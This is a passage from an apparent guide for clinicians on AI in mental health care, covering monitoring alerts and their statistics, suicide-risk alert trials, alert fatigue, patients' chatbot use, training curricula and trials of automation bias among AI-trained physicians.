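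A model can become less accurate in a new population for ordinary reasons. A model trained on students might learn that staying at home all day is associated with low mood, but a retired man with bad knees or a woman who works from her kitchen may stay home for other reasons. New parents can sleep badly without relapsing. Phones also differ, and one that turns off location tracking to save its battery may make an active person look housebound. Roca and colleagues' list of technical risks includes using a system outside the setting where it was validated and performance drift over time.

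A model's accuracy is hard to measure when the outcome is rare. If a study includes ten relapses and the model detects eight, its sensitivity is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%. Suicidal crises are rarer than relapses in most services, so a study needs a great many patients to produce reliable figures. A clinician choosing a tool should ask how many people in the study had the outcome.

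For now, a change in phone data is best treated as a reason to ask the patient how things are. It's weak grounds for a diagnosis or a change of medication.

### A week with 200 patients

Suppose a clinic monitors 200 patients, and in a given week four of them deteriorate. The system has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags three of the four and misses one. It also flags 10% of the 196 who are fine, which is about 20 people. (The figures are invented, but they aren't unusually harsh on the tool.)

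The staff therefore receive 23 alerts, of which three are correct. An alert means there is about a 13% chance that the patient is deteriorating, compared with 2% for the clinic as a whole. Because that risk is more than six times the average and a phone call takes little time, staff should follow up on each alert, but without assuming that the patient is in trouble, since about seven in eight are not.

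The system does not flag the other 177 patients, one of whom is deteriorating. The risk that a patient is deteriorating falls from 2% to about 0.6% once the system has checked and not flagged them. This is reassuring, but only about the things the system measures.

No alert can also mean no data. Someone who is getting worse may stop answering surveys, leave the phone in a drawer or delete the app. The system then has no new data on that patient, so his risk is still at least the 2% he started with, and perhaps more if withdrawing is part of how he gets ill. On many screens he could look the same as a patient who is doing well. Clinicians should find out whether their software distinguishes "checked, no alert" from "nothing received", and if it doesn't, someone has to check by hand.

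The clinic can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts, but it will miss more patients. The table shows one such change and what might happen if the original system performed worse in a different population.

| Setting | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | Chance that an alert is correct | Risk when there is no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: sensitivity 75%, specificity 90% | 3 | About 20 | 1 | 13% | 0.6% |
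| Higher threshold: sensitivity 50%, specificity 97% | 2 | About 6 | 2 | 25% | 1.0% |
| Different population: sensitivity 50%, specificity 80% | 2 | About 39 | 2 | 5% | 1.3% |

The higher threshold gives staff a third as many alerts, and a quarter of them are correct, so it will probably feel like a better system, but it misses twice as many people. Choosing between the two thresholds requires weighing benefits against harms, as with any threshold for action. In the last row, staff have more work and the system misses more patients. Staff might not notice, because they see the false alerts but rarely learn about the patients the system missed.

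### Pop-ups, passive warnings and alert fatigue

If eight therapists share those 200 patients, each gets about three alerts a week, and a correct one less than once every two weeks. After two months of phoning patients who are fine, a therapist may start to skim the alerts, then close them unread. This alert fatigue isn't simple carelessness, because she has correctly learned from experience that most alerts are false. Her mistake is to conclude that she doesn't need to check them.

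A clinic can display alerts quietly to make them less annoying, or have them interrupt people to make them harder to miss. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues compared the two approaches in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025). When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the system randomly chose whether to alert the clinician with a pop-up window or with the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel of the patient's record.

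Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 encounters with a pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the passive warning (4%), a difference far too large to be chance. But the notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of the 121 pop-up cases, so the rates of documented assessment were 22% with the pop-up and 4% with the passive warning.

A year earlier, before the same clinics had either kind of alert, notes recorded an assessment for 8% of patients with similar predicted risk. So the passive warning may have been worse than no warning, possibly because clinicians who could get both kinds of alert came to take the absence of a pop-up as a sign that all was well, which would lead to omission errors. The comparison with the previous year wasn't randomised, so this is only a guess.

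The trial can't show whether the pop-ups prevented any harm. The patients' average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the model had been accurate, about 19 of the 561 would have attempted suicide within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded attempts in either group. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, or the model's estimates may have been too high for neurology patients. The alerts are unlikely to explain the absence of attempts, because clinicians ignored most alerts. No suicidal thoughts were recorded afterwards either, which suggests that the records were incomplete.

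The trial also didn't measure alert fatigue, although Walsh and colleagues discuss it as the main drawback of interrupting people. The 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months, yet they didn't act on 58% of them. A therapist who gets three a week might act on a smaller share. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) suggests that passive alerts may cause less fatigue, but that is little benefit if clinicians never look at them.

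How often staff follow up alerts limits what the tool can achieve. If staff at the 200-patient clinic followed up 42% of alerts, and were no more likely to follow up correct alerts than false ones, they would reach between one and two of the four deteriorating patients each week. If they followed up 4%, they would reach about one patient every eight weeks, even though the tool's sensitivity would still be 75%.

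A sensible compromise is to interrupt staff only for signals that need action the same day, such as a patient reporting a plan for suicide, and to put slower changes on a list that a named person reads each morning. The clinic can also look for patients who set off the same false alert every week. If a patient works night shifts and her sleep keeps triggering alerts, someone should correct her baseline. The team should also be told when an alert turns out to be right, because otherwise they will mostly remember the false ones.

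### Planning the response

Before a service starts monitoring patients between sessions, it has to decide who will read the results and how soon. *Digital mental health treatment implementation playbook*, which draws on the experience of US healthcare organisations, found that some programmes had care managers or behavioural health specialists to review patients' data, while others had no formal process. In *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care*, a trial in clinics treating young people, the protocol was for clinicians to review feedback before each session or within seven days of it. That schedule is reasonable for tracking gradual progress but too slow for responding to a message about an overdose.

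A response plan might look like this. The times are suggestions, and each service would have to set ones it can keep.

| Signal | Who responds, and when | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reports suicidal thoughts in a phone survey | The app shows a crisis number immediately. The duty clinician reads the alert within an hour during opening times | Ring the patient and ask directly about suicide |
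| Questionnaire score is off track | The patient's therapist, before the next session | Discuss progress with the patient |
| Unusual sleep or movement | A named care manager, the next working day | Send a short message asking how things are |
| No data for a week | The same care manager | Find out whether the problem is the phone, the app or the patient |

The plan also needs a deputy for each person in it. An alert that goes only to a therapist who is on holiday is worse than no alert, because the patient may think somebody has seen it.

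**What patients are told about cover.** A clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed about three-quarters of the time. If alerts arrived evenly through the week, 17 or 18 of the 23 in the example week would come when nobody was there. Patients can easily assume that someone is always reading their answers. Someone who types "I can't do this any more" into an app at midnight may wait for a call instead of ringing a crisis line. Before monitoring starts, the clinician should tell the patient when staff read the answers and what to do at other times. It helps if the patient repeats this back, and the app should show it again next to any question about suicide.

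Lambert suggests that therapists raise an alert by saying that the client seems to feel worse than at the start of therapy, mentioning that most people feel some relief by this stage, and asking to talk about how therapy is going. This treats the score as a shared problem. Saying "The computer has flagged you as high risk" would frighten some clients and annoy others, and the computer is often wrong. With phone data, it is probably better to begin with an open question, such as "How has this week been?", and mention the data afterwards, because a client who first hears that he hasn't left the house for three days may feel accused.

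An alert can also help when the therapist never mentions it to the client. In one of Lambert's examples, a student kept asking her therapist for his opinion on wedding dresses, and he thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the system marked her as off track, and a follow-up questionnaire showed problems with social support. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to undermine the match. He suggested a joint session with the parents. The score contained none of these details, but it led him to reconsider an explanation he had accepted.

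The follow-up questionnaire in that example asks about four common obstacles: the relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and stressful events. Lambert found that about a third of off-track clients had problems within therapy, a third outside it, and a third in all four areas. A therapist who responds to every alert with more of the same technique will often be working on the wrong problem.

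**Consent.** The clinician should ask about each kind of data separately, because a patient who agrees to a questionnaire has not agreed to share their location. Patients need to know what the app collects, who can see it, how long the service keeps it and what an alert might lead to, including any call to a relative or the police. They should also be able to stop the monitoring without losing their treatment. Monitoring can put some patients in danger, such as a woman whose violent partner checks her phone and finds a survey question about home or a record of her visit to a lawyer.

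Monitoring can burden patients. Five short surveys a day for 12 weeks come to 420 prompts. Some patients find it useful to notice how their mood changes, but others will feel that the surveys keep reminding them of their illness. Passive sensing requires no effort from patients, yet a person with paranoid fears may find it harder to bear than any survey. People may also behave differently because someone is watching, for instance by leaving their phone at home before a night of drinking. The clinician and patient can agree on a date to review whether the monitoring has been worth it. If nobody has used the data in two months, the fair thing is to stop collecting it.

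### When the patient is already talking to a chatbot

Many patients get support from AI chatbots between sessions, and their clinics receive no information from those conversations. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. An estimated 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. About 43% of these users did so at least monthly, and 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though this doesn't show that the advice was good.

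Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Use was more common (27.7%) among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, but these users were no more likely than the others to have told anyone. So a therapist with 20 clients of this age might expect five or six to have used a chatbot this way, and perhaps one to have told a trusted adult.

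In a smaller survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42 of the psychology students who had used chatbots for their mental health were or had been in therapy, and 35 of them had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Half of the 42 had already finished therapy, some possibly before they first used a chatbot, so the figure may overstate how often clients do not tell their therapists about their chatbot use.

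Adults in treatment use chatbots too, often during crises. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30.1% of 812 patients questioned at a German psychotherapy clinic had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during a personal crisis, and 82 of those said it hadn't helped. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so these were not all emergencies. Users still generally rated chatbots well, so a client may sincerely recommend one for everyday worries even if it didn't help them in a crisis.

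Clients are unlikely to bring this up, so the clinician has to ask. Psychiatric Times' *Clinician Competence in the Age of Chatbots* recommends including it at intake, alongside sleep and substance use. A matter-of-fact opening works best, perhaps "A lot of people talk to ChatGPT or something similar about how they feel. Have you tried that?" If the client says yes, the next questions should be about what actually happened:

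- What did you ask it the last time, and what did it answer?
- Did you do anything differently because of that?
- Have you used it when you felt at your worst?
- Is there anything you've told it that you haven't told anyone else?

Diel and colleagues suggest looking for three kinds of chatbot use in particular: use in a crisis, use that reinforces symptoms, and use that replaces other people. The second is easy to overlook. A client with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask a chatbot 30 times a night whether he locked the door and get a reassuring answer each time. He would describe this as helpful, even though the reassurance would be keeping the compulsion going.

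If the clinician disapproves, the client will probably keep using the chatbot and stop talking about it. She could instead offer to read a recent exchange with the client and point out what she agrees with as well as what she doesn't. They can then add to the safety plan someone the client can ring instead of opening the app. The last of the four questions may matter most, because a man who has typed out his plans to a chatbot may feel that he has told someone, even though no person has read them.

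## What training programmes teach

Therapists who want to learn how to check an AI-drafted note, weigh an AI alert or ask clients about chatbots can find several lists of what they should know and at least one free course. These resources cover similar topics but differ on how much therapists need to understand about the technology. Few specify a number of training hours or a test.

*AI Competency*, a 2026 article on medical education, describes four steps in developing competencies: list them, design training to fit, choose ways to assess learners and decide what counts as a pass. In medicine, too, much of the discussion about AI has concentrated on the first step.

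### Lists and courses

*AI in Psychiatric Education and Training From 2016 to 2024* (Weightman, Chur-Hansen and Clark, 2025) presents an adapted version of the prototype competencies that Torous and colleagues wrote for psychiatrists in training. Torous and colleagues added AI to each of the six areas of competence used by the US accrediting body for residency programmes. Under patient care, for instance, a psychiatrist would use a chatbot to summarise information on a topic. Under communication, she would explain the risks and benefits of AI to patients and colleagues, and under systems-based practice, she would use AI to prevent adverse events.

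A training director could fit these into existing teaching without much trouble. But the adapted list mostly covers using and explaining AI. No entry requires the psychiatrist to find an error in a suggestion or decide whether to reject it, so a resident could satisfy the whole list and still follow every wrong suggestion she received.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed four domains for psychiatric learners that come closer to addressing that decision. Foundational understanding covers how language models work and how they commonly fail. Critical appraisal means checking AI output against authoritative sources. Practical application means using AI for tasks such as case preparation, and ethical discernment includes knowing when AI use is appropriate. Medical students would start with the foundations, residents would move on to application and ethics, and practising psychiatrists would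 join policy discussions. Zhou and colleagues don't assign critical appraisal to a stage, although clinicians need it most when a suggestion is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues describe a good way to teach learners when to override an AI. When the AI produces a list of possible diagnoses, the learner has to justify keeping or removing each one, using the patient's history and mental state examination. Suppose a chatbot suggests bipolar disorder for a client who is irritable and sleeps badly. The learner might remove it because the client has never had a period of unusually high energy, or might realise that she never asked him about this. The exercise would suit a counselling course just as well. Zhou and colleagues base their framework on published work and their teaching experience, not on a trial.

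*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) adapts six domains from primary care training for behavioural health consultants, who work inside medical clinics and often see patients on the day a doctor refers them. The domains are basic knowledge of AI, critical appraisal of tools, judgement about when to use them, technical skill, communication with patients and awareness of unintended consequences. They come from an article by Liaw (2022), who noted that US standards already called for family medicine residents to use information technology but that the field had done little to put this into practice.

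It helps to separate whether a tool works well from when to use it. An AI scribe that writes accurate notes may still be the wrong choice when a client wants to discuss a court case. Changaris and Niameh also recommend brief case-based teaching on where a tool's data came from, how well it works for different groups and when its output may be unsafe.

Sentio University's *Free Safe & Ethical Use of AI Course for Mental Health Professionals* is a full course, available now, in four weekly parts. They cover how AI works, its risks (including how to spot invented content), clinical brainstorming with a chatbot, and using AI to practise therapy skills. Participants get recordings of a live training, slides, competency checklists, prompt templates and a template for removing identifying details. Sentio University says more than 2,000 clinicians have downloaded the materials, but this doesn't show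 how many finished them or what they learned. Half the course teaches clinicians to get help from AI, so they may get more practice in requesting suggestions than in rejecting them.

*An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* (Brinck, Soldner and colleagues, 2026) summarises 13 recommendations for counsellors from an American Counseling Association work group. Some concern knowledge, such as the basics of AI, its capacity to discriminate and its limits in diagnosis. Others concern practice, such as avoiding over-reliance on AI, protecting data and helping clients talk about their own AI use. The National Board for Certified Counselors' 2024 principles list competence with AI separately from clinical competence. This distinction is useful for planning a course, because a counsellor who understands language models well may still miss signs of danger in a client, and an excellent clinician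 may trust a reference that a chatbot has invented.

None of these lists focuses mainly on child protection or case work, so a course for social workers would need its own cases. A worker who screens calls about children could practise deciding whether to send someone to the home when a software fault has lowered the risk score, as happened in Allegheny County.

| List or course | Audience | Main emphasis | Time | How learners show what they can do |
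|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torous and colleagues, as adapted by Weightman and colleagues | Psychiatrists in training | Using AI and explaining it | None set | No method given |
| Zhou and colleagues | Medical students, residents and practising psychiatrists | Understanding and appraising language models | No set hours; content depends on career stage | They justify each item on an AI's list of diagnoses |
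| Changaris and Niameh | Behavioural health consultants | Choosing tools and questioning their output | No set hours | Dashboards show their screening and follow-up across a caseload |
| Sentio University | Therapists, counsellors, supervisors, students and educators | Using general chatbots safely | Four weekly parts, on demand; total hours not stated | Competency checklists; no graded test or continuing education credit |
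| American Counseling Association work group, as summarised by Brinck and colleagues | Counsellors | Ethical use | Recommendations, not a course | No method given |

### What the American Psychological Association and its Division 29 ask

The American Psychological Association (APA) has no formal guidelines on AI use, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, but in 2025 it issued ethical guidance for psychologists in health care and a health advisory. The society reports that, under these two documents, clinicians need to know how to use their tools properly and monitor them with patient safety in mind. They should also teach clients how to judge mental health information from AI, warn them about its limits and encourage them to bring chatbots' advice to sessions. Psychologists remain accountable however sophisticated the tool is. The APA is particularly concerned about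 adolescents, people who are socially isolated, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or disordered thinking.

A course has to turn these duties into tasks a clinician can do. Monitoring a tool, for example, could mean rerunning saved test cases after each software update. Teaching clients to judge AI information could mean reading a chatbot's reply with them and looking up one of its claims.

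The society is the APA's Division 29. A work group wrote its September 2026 report, which recommends four general practices and is neither APA policy nor a practice guideline.

The first is to reason independently before consulting a model whenever feasible. Otherwise, the work group argues, the psychologist's analysis becomes a revision of the model's answer. If she reasons first, she can treat that answer as a second opinion. This is sensible, but it won't be enough alone. In the Swedish ear study, wrong advice still misled people who had made their own diagnoses first.

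The second practice is to verify what AI produces. A psychologist who asks about a law should read the law itself, and one who receives a list of references should check that each exists and supports the claim. The third is to protect confidentiality. Even without a name, a client's age, diagnosis and town, with a few details of his story, may be enough to identify him. The work group accepts that some cases can't be described in useful detail without identifying the client. A clinician should discuss those cases with a colleague or supervisor instead of an AI tool.

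The fourth is to review AI-assisted documentation before it enters a record. The work group wants the reviewer to look especially at treatment plans and the reasons for interventions, because AI scribes may record symptoms at length but include little about what the therapist did. A trainee who keeps reading symptom-heavy notes may start to think of her clients mainly in terms of their symptoms.

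The report also recommends that training programme staff learn the tools before they teach them. Trainees should sometimes write a case formulation or testing report without AI, and programmes should use oral exams and direct observation, since a chatbot can complete many written assessments. Programmes should also decide what a trainee does when she disagrees with an AI's suggestion but lacks the experience to tell which judgement is right. This step is easy to forget and probably matters more than more teaching on how AI works.

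### What researchers have measured

In May 2024, Weightman and colleagues searched for work on AI in psychiatric education and training. With later searches for reports and policies, they found 26 records from 2016 to 2024, 24 of them peer-reviewed. Half of the records were opinion pieces. Six were quantitative studies, three used mixed methods, one was qualitative and three took other approaches.

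Several studies tested the AI rather than clinicians who had learned about it. ChatGPT generally did well on psychiatry exam questions, particularly those for medical students. Other researchers added language processing to virtual-reality practice, which seemed to make it more lifelike. The most common theme, in ten of the 26 records, was that psychiatry needs an AI curriculum. Most of the support for this was expert opinion, with some interviews and surveys about what professionals wanted. One interview study had 20 participants, three of them psychiatrists.

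The review provides good evidence that people were asking for training, but only weak evidence about what it should cover. Weightman and colleagues recommend structured surveys of experts and focus groups with trainees to develop the core competencies, which suggests that the field was still at an early stage. They also wrote to nine organisations responsible for psychiatry training. Two sent relevant documents, and three replied that they had no formal AI policy yet, though some may have written one since.

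Learners' opinions of a course are not a reliable measure of what it taught them. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a study in which 156 psychology students practised diagnostic interviews with an AI-simulated patient. Although 94% reported meaningful improvement in identifying symptoms, their test scores did not differ significantly from those of earlier cohorts who had trained without the simulation. The students were learning to interview, not to judge AI suggestions, but a course on AI could easily produce the same gap between confidence and skill.

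### How much technical knowledge clinicians need

Course directors have no standard list of what to teach. *AI literacy in undergraduate medical education*, a 2026 review, found overlapping taxonomies for medical students but no single agreed one. *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023) drew six competency domains from interviews with 15 experts, but the interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when clinicians had little reason to think about writing prompts.

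*AI in the Health Sector*, a 2025 review, argues that health professionals don't need deep technical expertise but do need a solid grasp of how models learn, process data and support decisions. It compares this to ultrasound, which clinicians can interpret without fully understanding the physics. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* puts more emphasis on technical skill. It makes technical proficiency a separate competency and draws on a UNESCO framework that includes designing and refining AI systems.

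Among the authors whom Weightman and colleagues cite, Khanna and colleagues say that psychiatrists don't necessarily need expert knowledge of AI. Louie and colleagues say it is unclear how much detail a curriculum should include, because nobody has settled how much general psychiatrists will have to tell patients about matters such as data privacy. Starke and colleagues point out that psychiatric curricula are already at risk of becoming overloaded.

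A reasonable test of whether a technical fact is worth teaching is whether it would change what the clinician does. If she knows that a language model writes what is likely to come next, she'll check its output for plausible sentences about things nobody said. If she knows that somebody chose the cut-off for "high risk", she can ask who chose it and why. Learning how a neural network adjusts its weights probably won't change any decision she makes about a client.

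By this test, clinicians do need to know some statistics. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 article on physicians, covers the ability to judge whether a tool's reported performance applies to local patients and to recognise the tool's documented failures. Therapists need the same skills before they can interpret an alert.

People get better at reading ultrasound scans by looking at many images with someone who knows the answer, so the ultrasound comparison supports practice with cases at least as much as it supports teaching less theory. The comparison is also limited because a software update can change the mistakes a chatbot makes but not the physics of sound.

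Views on prompt-writing differ less than they first seem to. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy wants supervisors to teach trainees to write specific prompts with plenty of context, work out why a prompt failed and compare different versions. Small changes in wording can affect the answer considerably. But the same report ranks critical appraisal above technical understanding. Some AI outputs, such as risk scores and sleep alerts, also don't involve a prompt.

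More context also creates risks. Each added detail makes a client easier to identify, and the model may adopt a counsellor's mistaken theory if the prompt includes it. It is therefore worth teaching everyone who uses a chatbot to remove identifying details, give the facts before any theory, ask what else could explain them, and repeat an important question in a new chat. These habits would take about half an hour to teach. Longer lessons on prompting make sense for clinicians who use chatbots every day, though some of the techniques will stop being useful as the models change.

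### An illustrative programme of six sessions

The programme below combines the guidance and research described so far. It isn't an existing course, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It has six two-hour sessions. All the clients in it are invented, so nobody has to enter real client details into a tool.

The third session uses seeded-error cases, which are practice cases where the teacher has made some of the AI's suggestions wrong on purpose.

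| Session | Exercise | Proof of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How tools work and fail | Watch a ten-minute recorded session, then correct an AI-drafted note of it | A corrected note without the invented sentence and with the missing remark restored |
| 2. Reading accuracy figures | Work out what a vendor's figures would mean at two clinics | The share of alerts that would be correct at a third clinic, worked out alone and explained in one sentence |
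| 3. Judging seeded-error cases | Judge 20 cases, first alone and then with an AI suggestion | An answer sheet that shows how many wrong suggestions the trainee followed and how many right ones she rejected |
| 4. Deciding on overrides | Decide what to do for two clients who say the same thing but whose risk scores used different information | A written record that correctly identifies which evidence is new |
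| 5. Handling monitoring alerts | Sort a Monday-morning list of 12 patients | A list with a first step and a deadline for every patient, including those who sent no data |
| 6. Explaining AI use to patients | Explain an AI scribe to someone playing a client | The "client" can say what the tool records, how the clinic stores it and how to refuse |

In the first session, before trainees open the AI's draft note, they write down the three or four things the next reader must know. The draft might state that the client denied suicidal thoughts, although nobody asked him, and leave out his remark about counting tablets. A trainee who rewrites the whole note hasn't done the task, because a busy clinic wouldn't have time for that and she may have added mistakes of her own. The prompting habits fit into the last half hour.

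The second session could use the example of a tool that its vendor advertises as 90% accurate, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Trainees should find that about 30% of its alerts are correct at a clinic where 5% of clients will have the outcome, and about 7% at a clinic where 1% will. Its overall accuracy is about 90% at both clinics, so the exercise should teach them to ask vendors for more than that figure.

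In the third session, the AI gets 12 cases right and eight wrong, but the trainees know only that it makes some mistakes. At four minutes a case, the exercise takes 80 minutes and leaves 40 for discussion. If a trainee follows three of the wrong suggestions and rejects three of the right ones, her over-reliance is 38% and her under-reliance is 25%, and those six cases are the ones to go through with her. Each case needs enough information for her to tell whether the suggestion is wrong, or she'll only be guessing.

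These rates are better suited to giving feedback than to passing or failing trainees, because eight wrong suggestions are too few to give a precise figure. At the end, the teacher should tell trainees that their own tools may be wrong much less than 40% of the time. Otherwise some will go back to work and reject too many of the tools' suggestions.

In the fourth session, two clients whom a program has labelled "low risk" both say they feel hopeless. The first client ticked that answer on the questionnaire used to produce his score, so his remark mostly repeats information the program already had. The second client's questionnaire had no question about hopelessness, so his remark is new evidence. Ringing either client could be reasonable, so the teacher marks the reasons and not the decision.

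This session is also the time to agree on a rule for trainees who disagree with an AI but can't say why. The rule might be to take the case to a supervisor the same day, or before the client leaves if safety is in question.

The Monday list in the fifth session has one patient who reported suicidal thoughts on Saturday night, two whose questionnaire scores are off track, five with unusual sleep and four who have sent nothing for a week. One of the five with unusual sleep has just started night shifts. Most trainees will probably ring the first patient straight away. It is harder to notice that four patients without alerts may also need attention, and that somebody should find out what the clinic had told the first patient about weekend cover.

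In the last session, trainees learn to talk plainly with clients about AI. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy recommends that trainees explain what an AI scribe captures, how the clinic stores recordings and transcripts, and that clients can decline without consequences. Trainees can then practise asking clients about their own use of chatbots. Sentio University teaches therapists to check how a client uses AI, link that use to the goals of therapy and remind the client of AI's limits.

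The person playing the client should ideally come from outside the course, because other trainees already know the answers. If that person leaves thinking that the computer listens for signs of lying, the trainee needs to try again, even if everything she said was accurate.

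## What reduces these errors: training, practice with faulty advice and changes in procedure

The six-session programme is based on the assumptions that trained clinicians resist wrong advice better than untrained ones, and that clinicians stay more independent if they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, and software changes such as warning lights and explanations, mostly on physicians and engineering students. No published trial seems to have tested any of these measures on therapists, counsellors or social workers, so the results apply to those professions only by analogy.

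### Three trials with AI-trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues have run three randomised trials in Pakistan. All the physicians took a course on AI, then had about 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases.

| Trial | What both groups had | What only one group had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access trial, 58 physicians | AI training and the usual reference sources | GPT-4o | 71.4% with GPT-4o, 42.6% without |
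| Wrong-advice trial, 44 physicians | AI training and GPT-4o's advice | Planted errors in the advice on three of six cases | 73.3% with the errors, 84.9% without |
| Traffic-light trial, 72 physicians | AI training and ChatGPT-5.1's advice, with planted errors in three of six cases | Accuracy figures and a coloured light | 7.6 points higher with the figures and light |

The percentages measure reasoning as well as the final answer. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the access trial's registration, describes the scoring. A physician names three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chooses one and proposes up to three next steps. Each part earns points, so a physician who scores 70% may have chosen the right diagnosis but lost points on the evidence.

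The access trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 of the 60 physicians who joined finished it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that those with GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher than the others after statistical adjustment and took about as long, roughly ten minutes a case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But according to LUMS, the physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to red flags and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seems to have missed.

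LUMS says the study points to training as essential. But both groups of physicians had completed 20 hours of training, so the 27.5-point difference measures what access to GPT-4o adds for trained physicians. Evidence for the training itself has to come from comparison with other trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the US trial, in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference. Training could explain why the Pakistani physicians gained so much more, but so could their lower starting point. They scored 43% without AI, compared with 74% in the US trial, and so had far more room to improve.

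The wrong-advice trial is the most directly relevant to overrides. NEJM AI published it in 2026, and its preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had spent 20 hours learning what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

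Physicians whose advice contained errors scored 14.0 points lower after adjustment. They chose the correct diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Both differences are averages over six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice, which is large for people who had recently studied how to evaluate AI output.

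### What the wrong-advice trial leaves open

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points on average from the same errors, the course prevented more than half of the damage, but if they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it prevented none. To measure the effect of training, a trial would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or faulty advice. It would also have to check whether the trained physicians had started to reject good advice.

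The trial also had no group without AI, as its registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), shows, so we don't know whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. In the access trial, physicians without AI scored only 42.6%, which suggests that advice with errors in half the cases might still be better than none. But the two trials tested different people at different times, and a good average score could hide serious harm in the three cases with errors.

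Zwaan and colleagues, who proposed the framework for comparing clinicians' errors with an AI's, object that wrong advice from a colleague misleads people in the same way. If so, the 14 points measure the effect of bad advice in general, and "automation bias" may be the wrong name for it.

Patients lose just as much if the objection is right, but it affects what a course should teach. If people defer to any confident adviser, learning how language models work will help them less than a habit of checking claims, whoever makes them. A counsellor could practise this on a referral letter as well as on a chatbot's answer. AI still deserves some special attention because one tool can give the same bad advice to every therapist in a service, whereas a mistaken colleague usually misleads only the few people who ask him.

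### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

If clinicians still make these errors after training, warnings in the software might help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in the traffic-light trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a rating and a coloured light based on the average of three language models' assessments. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or substantial.

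According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light is red if the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three are 100% confident, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, for example, confidence ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 90% average 93%, so it is orange.

The 7.6 points combine all six cases and both additions, so we can't tell from them whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice or made better use of the right advice. The accuracy figure may have produced most of the improvement, in which case a clinic could print it at the top of the screen.

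The harder problem is that the light may miss errors that nobody planted. As registered, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also wrote the advice, so only two of the ratings came from other models. GPT-5.1 may well rate its answer as doubtful after a researcher inserts a mistake into it, but it is less likely to do so when the mistake is its own.

The other two models could share that mistake. If three models each independently miss one error in five, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, that figure is 20%. Models that learned from similar texts will probably fall somewhere in between, and the trial can't show where.

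In therapy, the models may also all rely on the same incomplete record. If an AI scribe leaves out the client's remark about counting his tablets, all three models will assess a record of low mood and poor sleep. They could all rate him as low risk, and the light would stay orange or even turn green. Before relying on such a light, a service should test it on the tool's own past errors, including some caused by missing information.

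The light can also lead clinicians to reject right advice. Suppose it turns red for 70% of wrong suggestions and 15% of right ones. In a trial where half the suggestions are wrong, 82% of red lights will mark an error, but in a clinic where one suggestion in ten is wrong, only 34% will. Clinicians there who treat red as "wrong" would throw out more good advice than bad, and those who learn that most red lights are false alarms may stop looking at them. Treating a red light as a reason to check would be better, because checking takes time but doesn't discard the suggestion.

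### Practising with faulty advice

Most of the evidence on practising with errors comes from a laboratory in Berlin, where engineering students looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. A program warned them of faults, diagnosed each one and recommended a repair. The students could check a diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

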